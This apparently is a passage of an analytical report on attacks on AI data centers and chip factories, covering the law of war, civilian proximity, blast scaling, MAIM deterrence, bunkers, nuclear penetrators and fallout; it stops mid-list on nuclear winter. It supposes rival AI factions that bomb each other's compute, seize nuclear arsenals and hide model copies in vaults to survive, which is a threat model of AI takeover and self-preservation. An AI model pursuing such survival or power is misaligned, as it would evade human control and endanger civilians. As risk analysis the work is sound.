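The laws of war normally protect civilian buildings. According to UNIDIR, a data center can lose that protection only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer quoted by The Intercept, says this depends on what a specific facility is doing at a specific moment.

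The legal question is easiest for a data center that works solely or mainly for an army. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard, told The Intercept that such centers are lawful targets, including those that support the Pentagon's main cloud program. He also thinks a center could become a lawful target while it is training an AI model that an army is using in its operations, but that having helped to build the model in the past would not be enough.

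Most commercial data centers are harder to classify, because they serve civilians and may serve an army too. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says that under the dominant legal view, military use can turn the entire building into a military objective. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, whose article The Intercept also quotes, write that the attacker must still weigh the harm to civilians and must destroy only the area with the military servers if that is possible. The two positions are compatible, because the law can limit how much of a building an army may destroy even when the whole building is a military objective.

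In practice, the duty to spare civilian servers may protect very little. Cloud providers often can't tell which of their customers' work is military, so an attacker would rarely know which racks to aim at. Castellanos-Jankiewicz suggests that an army may itself create a legal problem by putting military systems on a cloud it shares with civilians. UNIDIR asks, but doesn't answer, whether governments must physically separate military and civilian systems.

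UNIDIR also argues that backups should not count in judging the military advantage of an attack, so a data center can be a lawful target even if all its work would move elsewhere within minutes. That seems debatable, since an attack that barely interrupts the enemy's work offers little advantage. If UNIDIR is right, customers' backups protect their data but give the building no legal protection.

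Public evidence doesn't settle whether the attacks of 2026 were lawful. UNIDIR found no public information on whether the AWS sites were supporting military operations when Iran struck them. Russia's defense ministry said the Ukrainian centers processed intelligence data, then posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox". The founder of one Ukrainian hosting company thought Russia's real aim was to disrupt business and spread panic. Ukraine called its own strikes retaliation, but their legality depends on how the buildings were being used rather than on who struck first.

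The technicians are civilians, and an attacker may not target them unless they take a direct part in the fighting. UNIDIR does not decide whether running a data center that the military partly uses counts as direct participation.

### Attackers that care less about people

All three attackers had reasons to limit their attacks. Iran wanted to punish American companies and threaten worse, according to the Modern War Institute article, and a threat works only if the attacker leaves something to destroy later. Each government also risked retaliation, and Ukraine answered Russia's campaign in kind within about two weeks. That risk didn't prevent the attacks on data centers, but it may have affected how far the governments went.

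The Balakovo strike suggests how much such limits could matter. The data center gets its electricity from a nearby nuclear power plant, and a large hydroelectric dam is close by. Neither facility reported any damage. A faction that wanted to shut the machines down permanently and didn't care about people might treat the power plant as part of the target. The harm could then be far out of proportion to the value of the data center.

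But restraint only partly explains the low casualties. Russia showed little restraint on October 19, when its attacks across Ukraine also damaged more than ten energy facilities and left at least 550,000 households without electricity. Because these campaigns overlap, no one can tell from them how much harm a year of strikes on data centers alone would do.

The harm to people also depends on whom a data center serves. The data centers that states hit in 2026 mostly served people, whereas one that ran only an AI faction's own systems might have no human customers to harm.

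The attackers of 2026 also left most of the backups alone. AWS customers could move to regions in other countries because Iran wasn't trying to erase every copy of their data. A faction trying to eliminate a rival AI would have to destroy the rival's backups too. UNIDIR warns that even a state might feel compelled to strike data centers in neutral countries to cut off an enemy's cloud. An AI faction could attack data centers in dozens of countries, including those where people had moved their data for safety.

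## How close data centers and chip factories are to people

The strikes of 2026 hurt few people at the data centers, partly because few people were near them. Far more people live near other sites. Most American data centers are in or around cities, although many of the largest new AI campuses are being built in the countryside. Chip factories are much harder to build in remote areas because they need thousands of skilled workers.

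### What draws data centers toward cities and away from them

NYU Tandon's *Inside the Urban Machine* mapped 4,283 data centers in the contiguous United States and found 97.5 percent of them in metropolitan areas or the smaller "micropolitan" areas around towns. The capacity of local power plants was the best predictor of where data centers stood. Closed coal plants near cities also attract them, because the power lines and grid connections are still there. Data centers also cluster around IT workers and fast internet connections.

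Data centers can respond faster when they are close to users. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a data center 2,000 kilometers away adds about 20 milliseconds to a round trip. That delay can matter for financial trading or video games, but it hardly matters to someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot to finish its answer. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) adds that nearby sites reduce bandwidth costs for companies answering users' queries, and that training a model depends far less on location.

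A training site mainly needs land and a lot of electricity. The Modern War Institute article by Vogt and Kollars lists plans for an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana. A proposed campus in rural Utah would cover 40,000 acres, about the land area of Washington, D.C., and have its own gas pipeline and 9-gigawatt power station. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) describes a worldwide shift from data centers scattered near their users to large AI clusters in fewer places.

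Opposition from residents also pushes builders away from some places, and several American counties have already suspended new construction. But *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025) points out that an undeveloped site needs new roads, transmission lines, water pipes and sewers. This helps explain why many Texas data centers are in the suburbs of Dallas and Houston, some of them close to homes.

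In *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, Seets and Radde (2026) found that 87 percent of operating data centers are in urban areas, but 67 percent of planned ones are in rural areas. (Their urban share is lower than the NYU figure partly because metropolitan areas consist of whole counties, including farmland.) Rural sites can still be close to urban areas. The few sites that the NYU researchers found outside metropolitan and micropolitan areas were on average only 8.5 miles from the nearest urban edge.

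### Why chip factories stay near cities

A chip factory runs day and night and needs engineers nearby to keep its machines working. It also needs specialists from the companies that made the machines, and steady deliveries of very pure chemicals. When many factories share a district, suppliers can open workshops there and engineers can change jobs without moving house, so each new arrival makes the district more attractive to others.

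Hsinchu, in northwestern Taiwan, is a good example. ALSA's *Hsinchu Panorama* describes an engineering university whose main campus is next to the Hsinchu Science Park, and FINDIT's *Hsinchu Startup Ecosystem* describes close ties among the city's companies, universities and research institutes. A company that moved its fab to a desert would leave these institutions and companies behind. An AI faction would need the existing fabs until robots replaced the engineers, if they ever did. After that, it could build fabs almost anywhere with power and water.

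### How many people live nearby

The table compares Hsinchu with Loudoun County, Virginia, and Taylor County, Texas. Loudoun County, outside Washington, is the center of northern Virginia's data center industry. Taylor County contains most of Abilene, which has one of the largest AI campuses. The figures for Hsinchu come from IGES's *Hsinchu City*, and those for Loudoun County come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Loudoun County, Virginia*. Taylor County's population comes from City Population's *Taylor*, and its density comes from SimpleMaps' *Taylor County TX United States*.

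| Place | Population | People per square mile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hsinchu City | 456,475 (2023) | About 11,400 |
| Loudoun County | 449,749 (2025) | About 870 |
| Taylor County | 148,813 (2024) | About 160 |

Hsinchu and Loudoun have nearly the same population, but Loudoun has 13 times as much land. Abilene is remote only compared with these two places. According to *Abilene, Texas* (Cross, 2025), about 81 percent of the metropolitan area's residents live in Taylor County, so the county's average population density covers both city streets and nearly empty ranchland.

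Seets and Radde of the Pew Research Center found that 38 percent of Americans, or roughly 130 million people, live within five miles of at least one operating data center. They used the locations of all American sites listed in Data Center Map, an industry database, as of February 2026. Adding the planned sites raises the share to 42 percent. Nine in ten data centers are within five miles of another, so people who live near one could be close to several attacks.

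Five miles is much farther than the blast from an ordinary bomb reaches. EDGI's *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* finds that about 4 million people live within one mile of 550 data centers, which are just under a tenth of all data centers in the United States. That implies an average density of at least 2,300 people per square mile around those sites, well above Loudoun's. The sample covers only sites with environmental permits, so multiplying the 4 million by ten would give a poor estimate for the whole country.

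A count at this scale depends on exactly where people live within each census block. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026), a study of air pollution, divides each block's population among its buildings according to their footprints, then adds up the people inside the polluted area. This is better than spreading people evenly across the block, including its parking lots and fields. The method could still miscount people near a data center, because it would assign residents to the data center itself unless someone removed that building from the map. Census figures also count people where they live, so they leave out engineers who commute to a science park.

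### The same blast in three places

Suppose a weapon kills half the people within an area of one square mile, which is a circle with a radius of about 0.56 miles, and nobody outside it. A larger weapon does the same over ten square miles. Assume that people are spread evenly at the densities in the previous table and have no warning. (Both weapons are invented.)

| Place | Deaths, one square mile | Deaths, ten square miles |
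| --- | --- | --- |
| Hsinchu City | 5,700 | 57,000 |
| Loudoun County | 435 | 4,350 |
| Taylor County | 80 | 800 |

The smaller weapon kills about seven times as many people in Hsinchu as the larger one does in Taylor County. Killing 5,700 people at Taylor County's density would require a weapon that covered 71 square miles. Because the area a blast damages grows more slowly than the yield, the explosion would have to be roughly 600 times as powerful. Location can therefore affect the number of deaths more than the choice of bomb does.

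This doesn't hold for every weapon. A cyberattack that erased a fab's software would kill nobody directly, and a drone accurate enough to hit one building would mostly endanger the people inside it. Distance also protects less against very large explosions. A circle of 71 square miles has a radius of nearly five miles, so one centered on a campus at the edge of Abilene would cover many of the city's streets.

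### Chemicals, fuel and power plants

A bomb can also release chemicals stored at its target. Chip factories process silicon with strong acids, poisonous gases, and gases that catch fire on contact with air. Their leak detectors and automatic valves are designed for accidents, and a bomb could break them along with the pipes. At Hsinchu's density, a toxic cloud covering a tenth of a square mile would reach about 1,100 people. The number harmed would depend on the gas, the wind, and whether people were indoors.

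Data centers hold fewer poisons than chip factories but a lot of fuel. Diesel generators burn roughly 270 liters per megawatt-hour, so a 160-megawatt site with two days' supply would store about 2 million liters. A fire in those tanks would send thick smoke over the neighborhood. LA School Report's *Nearly 1,900 U.S. Public Schools Within a Mile of a Data Center* suggests that some of the neighbors would be schools. Large battery rooms can also give off toxic fumes when they burn.

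Power plants near data centers can be a much greater hazard. Serious damage to a nuclear plant, like the one near Sberbank's site at Balakovo, could contaminate land far beyond the area a conventional bomb could damage. A remote data center with its own gas-fired plant avoids that danger, though its gas pipeline can burn.

### A proposal to threaten AI projects with sabotage

The best-known proposal for keeping data centers away from cities is part of a plan for deterrence between states that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect governments to fear any rival close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it, and either would threaten other countries' survival. They therefore expect states to sabotage such projects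 before completion, and think the threat of sabotage could discourage states from starting them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

They describe a series of increasingly severe attacks and think physical strikes on data centers are probably unnecessary. The right-hand column of the table is an inference about how much building facilities far from people would help them at each step.

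| Step | Examples in the proposal | What remote siting would change for people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages and devices | Nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing models, making chips fail more often | Nothing |
| Open sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants | Little, if towns use the same power |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centers or their power plants | Far fewer direct deaths at the data centers |
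| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many data centers, threats to assets unrelated to AI | Nothing for people near the other assets |

Hendrycks and colleagues note that the nuclear superpowers put missile silos and command centers far from major population centers. They write that this principle "would, by analogy, advise placing large AI datacenters in remote areas", so that an attack would not put cities "into the crossfire". Their advice is three sentences long, gives no minimum distance or population limit, and doesn't cover chip factories or power plants.

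Their main critics argue more about the threat itself than about where to build. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats two of the objections in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), an early response from RAND. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that neither could tell when a rival's progress had become dangerous enough to justify a war. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) develops the second objection. If Mazarr is right about nuclear weapons, putting a campus a few miles outside a town would do little to protect the town.

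Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that an attack would achieve much, because the victim could rebuild its data centers or move the training elsewhere. They also think fear of escalation might stop a state from attacking. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, argues that if sabotage only delays a project, the threat of it is too weak to deter a government that thinks its survival is at stake. Most important for bystanders, the paper concludes that the attacker would probably have to threaten things unrelated to AI as well.

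Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the race to superintelligence creates most of these dangers, whether or not their proposal is adopted. They suggest fully automated AI research as a line that rivals should not cross. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that deterrence can work without an exact line. For example, the United States has never said precisely which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has shut down the US power grid.

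The reply about exact lines is fairly convincing, but the one about delay is weaker. Hendrycks and Khoja say sabotage would still be useful against a determined rival because defending against it is expensive. If the rival paid for the defenses and carried on, they say, other states could consider unspecified "sober next steps". Those steps could easily include the wider attacks that MIRI warns about in its essay.

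### If power, ports and factories are targets too

Building data centers and chip factories far from people protects people from attacks on those sites. It protects them much less if a faction also attacks things that have to be near people or that people also use.

Suppose a faction has 20 data centers and its rival hits each with the smaller weapon from the earlier example. The strikes kill 8,700 people at Loudoun's density and 1,600 at Taylor County's. Suppose the rival also causes the invented blackout from the first section, which kills 30,000 people in a year. Moving the data centers to the countryside cuts the total from 38,700 to 31,600. Leaving them in Loudoun but giving them separate power, so that the rival has no reason to attack the public grid, cuts the total to 8,700. Separate power therefore saves about four times as many lives as distance in this example. A site like the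 one proposed in Utah could offer both.

Even if data centers had their own power, there would still be reasons to attack the grid, because fabs and transformer plants use it too. The rest of the supply chain is also much harder to move. Ports need harbors, most of which have cities around them, and fabs need the workers who live in places like Hsinchu. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the supply chains for the best AI hardware are fragile enough for powerful states to block them for months or years. A state could do that with export bans, but an AI faction with no trade to withhold might bomb the factories. If its rival's data centers were well defended, the factories could become the more attractive target.

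The nuclear comparison has the same limit. The superpowers put their missiles in sparsely populated areas, but their war plans still included targets in and around cities, where much of the industry and government was. The remote silos made people in those cities safer only from attacks on the silos themselves.

Building data centers far from one population can endanger another. Brookings describes how cheap energy, investment and easy permits have drawn American AI projects to the Gulf, where Iranian drones have since hit data centers. In Taiwan, companies are building new data centers in the south, away from crowded Taipei. Vogt and Kollars suggest that this might give China a reason to seize the south, which most invasion scenarios treat as less important than the area around the capital.

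Some of MAIM's critics would rather make AI systems harder to destroy. Mazarr proposes hiding, dispersing and hardening them, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors resilience. Dispersal could help people if it made each site too unimportant to attack. *In wartime, megascale data centers may make way for distributed architectures* cites a report that countries are considering smaller, scattered data centers partly to avoid collateral damage. But small sites fit easily into office buildings, as they did in Kyiv, and attacking all of them would bring the war into many more neighborhoods than attacking one large campus.

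UNIDIR notes that the law of war requires states to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from attacks. This gives governments a legal reason to keep data centers away from people. An AI faction would have no such duty. If its rival cared about people, the faction might put its most important machines under a crowded city, where the rival would hesitate to bomb them. The crowd wouldn't protect the machines from a rival that didn't care, so the faction would have little reason to choose the city except for its power lines and workers.

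## Burying and hardening computers, and the larger bombs this invites

A faction that doesn't want to hide its computers among people can instead reinforce the buildings that house them or put them underground. Good hardening would stop drones like those that hit data centers in 2026. But an attacker whose bombs no longer work may switch to bigger ones, which would do more damage to nearby houses that haven't been hardened. The attacker might even use a nuclear weapon, whose fallout can kill people far downwind. No one has reported an attack on a bunker full of AI chips, so the evidence comes from weapons physics, the bombing of Iran's underground uranium plants, and an American study of nuclear weapons designed to destroy bunkers.

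### How protection leads to bigger bombs

An explosion sends out a wave of pressure that weakens as it spreads. According to *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, a standard reference book, the distance that a given pressure reaches grows with the cube root of the yield. Doubling that distance therefore takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the yield. Ordinary explosives follow the same rule.

Suppose a one-ton bomb can wreck a data center if it lands within 20 meters, and damages houses out to 200 meters. If the owner reinforces the building so that the same bomb has to land within 10 meters, an attacker whose bombs still miss by 20 meters needs an eight-ton bomb. That bomb damages houses out to 400 meters, which is four times the area. The table continues this example, in which all the starting figures are invented.

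| A one-ton bomb must land within | Explosive needed at 20 meters | Houses damaged out to | Area of damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 meters | 1 ton | 200 meters | 0.13 square kilometers |
| 10 meters | 8 tons | 400 meters | 0.5 square kilometers |
| 5 meters | 64 tons | 800 meters | 2 square kilometers |
| 2 meters | 1,000 tons | 2,000 meters | 13 square kilometers |

The last row represents a one-kiloton nuclear weapon. Even the MOAB, at about 11 tons, falls well short of the third row. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (Lieber and Press, 2016) gives the main American bunker-busting bomb a yield of 3 to 5 tons of TNT and the weakest American nuclear weapon a yield of roughly 300 tons. By the cube-root rule, the nuclear weapon would produce a given pressure about four times as far away.

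Houses are much weaker than the targets such weapons are meant for. Many structures suffer some damage at about half a pound per square inch above normal air pressure, according to *Air Blast Phenomena in Air and Surface Bursts*. The National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005) puts the pressure for destroying missile silos at 1,000 to 5,000 pounds per square inch. A bomb that crushed a data center built like a silo would therefore damage houses far beyond it.

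### What better aim can do

The attacker can also respond by aiming better. If its bombs miss by half as much, it needs only an eighth of the yield, and the area where houses are damaged shrinks to a quarter. In the example, landing the original one-ton bomb 10 meters from the target would cancel out the first round of reinforcement.

Real weapons have improved by much more than that. According to a brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, a single submarine-launched warhead once had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo and now has about a 90 percent chance. If warheads scatter in the same bell-curve pattern as the bombs in the earlier example, cutting their typical miss distance to a fifth would produce this improvement. Getting it from yield alone would take about 120 times the explosive power.

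Better aim can also reduce fallout. If a nuclear weapon explodes high enough that its fireball doesn't touch the ground, it produces little local fallout unless it rains. According to an ISSF review of Lieber and Press's work, accurate low-yield weapons could destroy hardened targets this way. But the National Research Council found that against the hardest targets, the weapon has to explode below that height, however accurate it is.

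Burying a target also limits how much accuracy helps an attacker. A bomb that lands exactly above a tunnel 300 meters down is still 300 meters away from it. Halving the typical miss from 100 meters to 50 would cut the yield needed against a surface target to an eighth, but it shortens the distance to this tunnel only from 316 meters to 304, which cuts the yield needed by about 11 percent. The National Research Council likewise found that accuracy matters less and yield matters more beyond a depth of about 150 meters.

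Lieber and Press point out that jamming, air defenses and bad weather can also make an attacker's weapons less accurate. If jamming doubled the miss distance, the attacker would need eight times the yield, just as if the defender had halved the distance at which the bomb worked. Jamming can therefore protect people nearby by making the attacker give up, but it puts them in more danger if the attacker has a bigger bomb.

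### Fordow

Burying a target can lead attackers to use larger bombs, as happened at Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain. According to CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*, Israel could seriously damage Iran's other nuclear sites in June 2025 but had no bomb that could penetrate deep enough to reach Fordow. On June 22 the United States dropped 12 of its 30,000-pound GBU-57 bunker busters there. Each had the explosive power of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, so all 12 together had at most a fifth of the power of the weakest American nuclear weapon.

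The Americans tried to make up for the limited reach of each bomb by dropping several in the same place. Accounts differ on the pattern. CSIS describes two bombs in each of six craters, while The War Zone's *GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator’s Results From Iran Strike Will Inform Its Future* reports six bombs down each of two holes.

An early American intelligence report estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back only a few months (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025), though President Trump said they had obliterated it. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) says the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also suggested a delay of months. According to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, the intelligence report found, with low confidence, that Fordow's lower levels were still operational behind collapsed entrances.

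Later assessments haven't settled the question. In August 2026, after further strikes, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that officials and experts thought the attacks had greatly slowed the program but not eliminated it. As much as 80 kilograms of highly enriched uranium might still be at Fordow, though nobody had independently confirmed this. In November, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) described Iran's main enrichment plants as "destroyed or badly damaged", but Iran still hadn't let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in 2025.

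Burial led to heavier bombs and may be leading to better ones. Al-Monitor's *Iran's Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump's military options* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has hurried to test munitions that may go deeper than the GBU-57. But the United States used none of its thousands of nuclear weapons, even though it couldn't be sure that conventional bombs would destroy the buried targets. It had strong political reasons for this restraint, which an AI faction might not share.

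### Why a nuclear weapon would burrow

A nuclear weapon that explodes on the surface sends most of its energy into the air. An earth-penetrating weapon survives hitting the ground and explodes a few meters down, where much more of its energy becomes a shock wave in the rock. The National Research Council's 2005 study found that this reduces the yield needed to destroy a deep bunker by a factor of 15 to 25. For example, a 300-kiloton weapon exploding three meters down produces about the same underground shock as a 6-megaton explosion on the surface. Going deeper adds fairly little to the shock and increases the risk that the weapon breaks.

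The study's estimates of how deep such weapons can reach fit the cube-root rule. It estimated that a 300-kiloton penetrator could reliably destroy bunkers down to about 200 meters, and that a one-megaton penetrator, with 3.3 times the yield, could do so down to about 300 meters, or 1.5 times the depth. By the same rule, destroying a bunker at 600 meters would take about 8 megatons. Most of the underground command posts and missile tunnels that the National Research Council described were less than 250 meters down, but a few were as deep as 700 meters.

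A bomb that explodes a few meters underground still spreads fallout. It blows out a crater and throws up soil mixed with radioactive material from the bomb, which the wind carries away. Containing a 300-kiloton explosion would require burying the weapon about 800 meters deep and carefully sealing the hole above it. A penetrator can't get nearly that deep in rock, and it leaves an open hole. Even a one-kiloton explosion needed about 100 meters of ground above it to be contained at the Nevada test site, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Earth-Penetrating Weapons*.

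For the same yield, a penetrator would therefore kill and injure about as many people as a surface explosion. It reduces casualties only if the attacker uses a smaller weapon, which the extra shock makes possible. The National Research Council compared two weapons that would produce the same shock 70 meters under Washington, D.C. A 10-kiloton penetrator would kill or seriously injure about 100,000 people, and a 250-kiloton surface explosion about 800,000. Fallout would cause most of the casualties in both cases.

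### Casualties in cities and remote places

The study calculated that attacks in or near dense cities could cause anywhere from thousands to more than a million casualties, and attacks on remote bunkers from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. Much of this variation comes from the wind. The table gives the estimated deaths, including later cancers, from a 300-kiloton penetrator at three imaginary sites, assuming everyone is outdoors.

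| Site | Deaths with the most favorable wind | Deaths with the least favorable wind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 kilometers from the center of a city of 3 million | 1 million | 2 million |
| 30 kilometers northwest of that site | 50,000 | Nearly 2 million |
| 60 kilometers from the nearest city and 13 from a small town | 15,000 | 800,000 |

The bottom row weakens the case for putting data centers in the countryside. Distance protects a city well from the blast of a conventional bomb, but not from nuclear fallout if the wind blows the wrong way. The advantage of a remote site also shrinks as weapons get bigger. In the study, a tenfold increase in yield roughly doubled casualties at the city site, where most people were already within reach, but multiplied them by 6 to 10 at the remote ones. By the same proportions, the eightfold increase needed to make up for halving a bomb's reach would not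 quite double casualties in the city but would multiply them by roughly five to eight at a remote site.

These figures are uncertain by about a factor of ten. Staying indoors would reduce casualties by a factor of up to four in the city and two to eight elsewhere. But the National Research Council assumed that the attacker knew the bunker's exact location and contents, which it called unlikely for most real targets. An unsure attacker might use a larger weapon or several smaller ones. Several explosions could also start fires whose smoke would affect the climate.

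### Nuclear weapons for buried targets

Governments already design nuclear weapons for buried targets. The United States has one built to penetrate the ground before exploding, the B61-11. Congress stopped work on a more powerful penetrator in 2005. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Congress Funds Nuclear Bunker-Buster Prototype*, reports that Congress has now authorized $57 million this year for a prototype of a new nuclear weapon against deeply buried targets. The United States also began producing the B61-13 bomb in May 2025. Williams (2026), the head of the agency that makes American nuclear weapons, told Congress that it was for "certain harder and large-area military targets."

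This is good evidence that digging encourages a state to build nuclear weapons for attacking bunkers, but not that the state would use them. *Bunker Busters* (Medalia, 2005), written for the Congressional Research Service, set out both sides of the same argument over the penetrator that Congress stopped. The weapon might make nuclear use less likely if it deterred an enemy, or more likely if deterrence failed, because a president would then find a nuclear weapon useful in more situations.

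An AI faction would also have to build a nuclear weapon, seize one or persuade a government to fire one on its behalf, all of which would be much harder than buying drones. The danger is greatest if a faction gains control of a state's arsenal, because the arsenal would already include weapons for attacking bunkers.

### The Emirati plan

The United Arab Emirates is probably the clearest example of a government rethinking AI buildings because of air attacks. It had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus covering 10 square miles in Abu Dhabi, but officials began revising the plan after Iran's strikes, according to six anonymous sources in Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The project will now probably become a network of data centers across the country.

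Officials are also considering putting some of the buildings underground. Sites with the most sensitive data, such as military data, might go inside mountains. The redesign includes air defenses and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that Dubai's new airport may have underground parts, so the Emirates may be taking the same approach beyond AI.

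Reuters couldn't find out how close the authorities were to settling on a new plan, or how it would affect costs. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review. The first phase, a 1-gigawatt site costing $30 billion, will apparently go ahead at its original location with some extra protection.

### What a bunker costs and how it gets rid of heat

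Building a new data center in a bunker that could withstand a nuclear attack costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, about twice the price of one above ground, according to Larry Hall, whose company sells bunkers (Jones, 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*). At that price, an average-sized data center would cost $200 million, not counting power, cooling or servers. Hall expects an underground site to take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years for an ordinary one.

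The cost of burying computers probably wouldn't by itself stop a rich government or an AI faction from doing it. If a 1-gigawatt site needed 5 million square feet (an invented figure), burying it would add about $5 billion, or a sixth of the cost of the first Emirati phase. The delay could matter more, because a faction might fall behind its rival while it dug.

Cooling is a harder problem. Jones reports that underground sites need more advanced cooling. An earlier Semafor article suggested that cooler temperatures underground would reduce the need for cooling equipment, which may be true of a small vault but not of a large AI site. A 1-gigawatt site gives off enough heat in a year to warm a cube of granite 900 meters on a side by about 20°C. Rock carries heat away very slowly, so the tunnel walls would soon be too warm to help. The operators would have to pump the heat to the surface, and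 the equipment that released it there would be hard to bury or hide.

Hall says his bunkers can run independently for at least a few years on sources such as diesel, wind turbines and nuclear reactors. A 160-megawatt data center running on diesel alone would need nearly 400 million liters a year. Unless it had its own reactor, it would almost certainly depend on a power line or gas pipeline. Even with its chips underground, a large data center would therefore still need some equipment above ground.

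### Stopping a buried site without a bigger bomb

An attacker may therefore not need to reach the chips. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Threats Go Deep*, an American weapons specialist said that every underground facility probably has "a collection of Achilles' heels." Another recommended a "functional kill", which means stopping a bunker from working, for example by attacking its entrances, rather than trying to destroy it. The National Research Council also noted that an attacker might disable a bunker, or the network it belongs to, without destroying it.

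Military bunkers typically have spare power, ventilation and communications, according to the National Academies' *Hard and Deeply Buried Targets*. These give them some protection against losing outside supplies. A command post can run for a long time on its own generators because it needs power mainly for lights, radios and air, but a large AI site needs as much electricity as a city. An attacker with ordinary bombs could stop the AI site by cutting its power or destroying its cooling equipment on the surface. Cutting the data cables would isolate the site but might leave its chips working on whatever they already had. Blocking the entrances would mainly prevent repairs.

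The strongest objection to the claim that burying computers invites nuclear attack is that the cheaper methods would usually work against a large site, so the attacker would have little reason to try anything bigger. Those methods could still harm many people if the site drew its power from the public grid. The hypothetical blackout in the first section killed 30,000 people, which is within the range of deaths in the study's remote nuclear attack.

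The cheaper methods may shut the computers down only temporarily, because the defender can repair a power line or a cooling plant much faster than it can replace the chips. The attacker would have to keep coming back, as the Allies did 22 times at Leuna. But a temporary shutdown may be enough. Suppose two factions have equal compute and each can double it in six months (an invented rate). If one shuts down the other and stops it from building for six months, it will have twice as much compute as its rival when the rival restarts.

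A nuclear weapon would be more tempting if the attacker wanted to make sure that its rival never came back. The target might then be a small vault, where the rival could keep copies of its models running until it had somewhere bigger to put them. A one-megawatt vault could power fewer than ten AI racks, so it could never match a large data center, but it would be much easier to keep running. It would need about 2.4 million liters of diesel for a year, not much more than a 160-megawatt site burns in two days. It would also have far fewer weak points, because it would produce little heat and would not rely on outside power.

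Even then, a nuclear attack would be worthwhile only if the attacker knew where every vault was. If the attack missed one, the rival could return, perhaps with a good reason to retaliate.

### Scattering computers instead of burying them

Such uncertainty is one reason to have many sites. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist quoted by Jones, says the cheapest way to protect data is to keep copies in different regions. A faction that also wanted to protect its compute would have to divide its machines among enough sites that losing a few wouldn't matter much.

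Spreading computers across several sites doesn't necessarily reduce the area that bombs damage. In the earlier example, protection halved the distance at which a bomb worked, so the attacker used one eight-ton bomb, which damaged houses over half a square kilometer. If the defender had built eight unprotected sites instead, the attacker could have hit each with a one-ton bomb. Those eight bombs would have damaged a full square kilometer with the same amount of explosive, because several small explosions spread their energy more efficiently than one large one.

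But dispersal is better for people than burial because ordinary bombs still work against small sites. An attacker that can destroy every site with drones has no reason to use nuclear weapons, at least until there are too many sites to attack one by one. This advantage depends on keeping the small sites out of office buildings, where some were in Kyiv.

Training still needs many chips close together, so a faction might do best with a mixture like the one the Emirates are considering, with most sites dispersed and a few underground. An attacker could disable most of the sites with conventional weapons. The few underground sites would probably hold whatever the faction most needed to keep, and would be the most likely targets of a nuclear weapon.

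## Conditions that machines survive and people do not

A nuclear attack on a buried computer site could spread fallout that would kill people but leave most computers working. A war between AI factions could create other such conditions without either side wanting to. Soot from burning cities could dim the sun for years, and an industry built for machines could take over farmland or overheat the planet. None of this has happened on a large scale, so the evidence comes from climate models, nuclear accidents and arguments about what AI-run industry would do.

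### What people and computers need

| Need | People | Computers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature | A body temperature within a few degrees of 37°C | Chips below roughly 100°C; cold weather mostly helps |
| Oxygen | Die within minutes without it | None |
| Water | A few liters of clean water a day | None for the chips, though many sites use it for cooling |
| Food | About 2,000 kilocalories a day | None |
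| Radiation | About 4 Gy at once kills half of those who get no treatment | Google's test chip still worked after 150 Gy, with errors along the way |
| Electricity | Can live without it if food and water still arrive | Stop within a second |

People do better than machines only when the electricity fails, and even then computers have an advantage, because they can go without power for much longer than people can go without food. If a data center shut down for two years and stayed dry, most of its machines would probably start again when the power came back.

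### Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is a long period of cold and weak sunlight that could follow a nuclear war. It would develop in four steps:

1. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire, and the burning buildings and fuel give off black soot.
2. If the fires merge into a firestorm, a single huge fire that draws in air from all sides, the rising heat carries the soot up 10 kilometers or more.
3. Sunlight warms the soot, which heats the air around it and rises further, into the stratosphere. Rain doesn't form there, so the soot can stay up for years and spread around the world.
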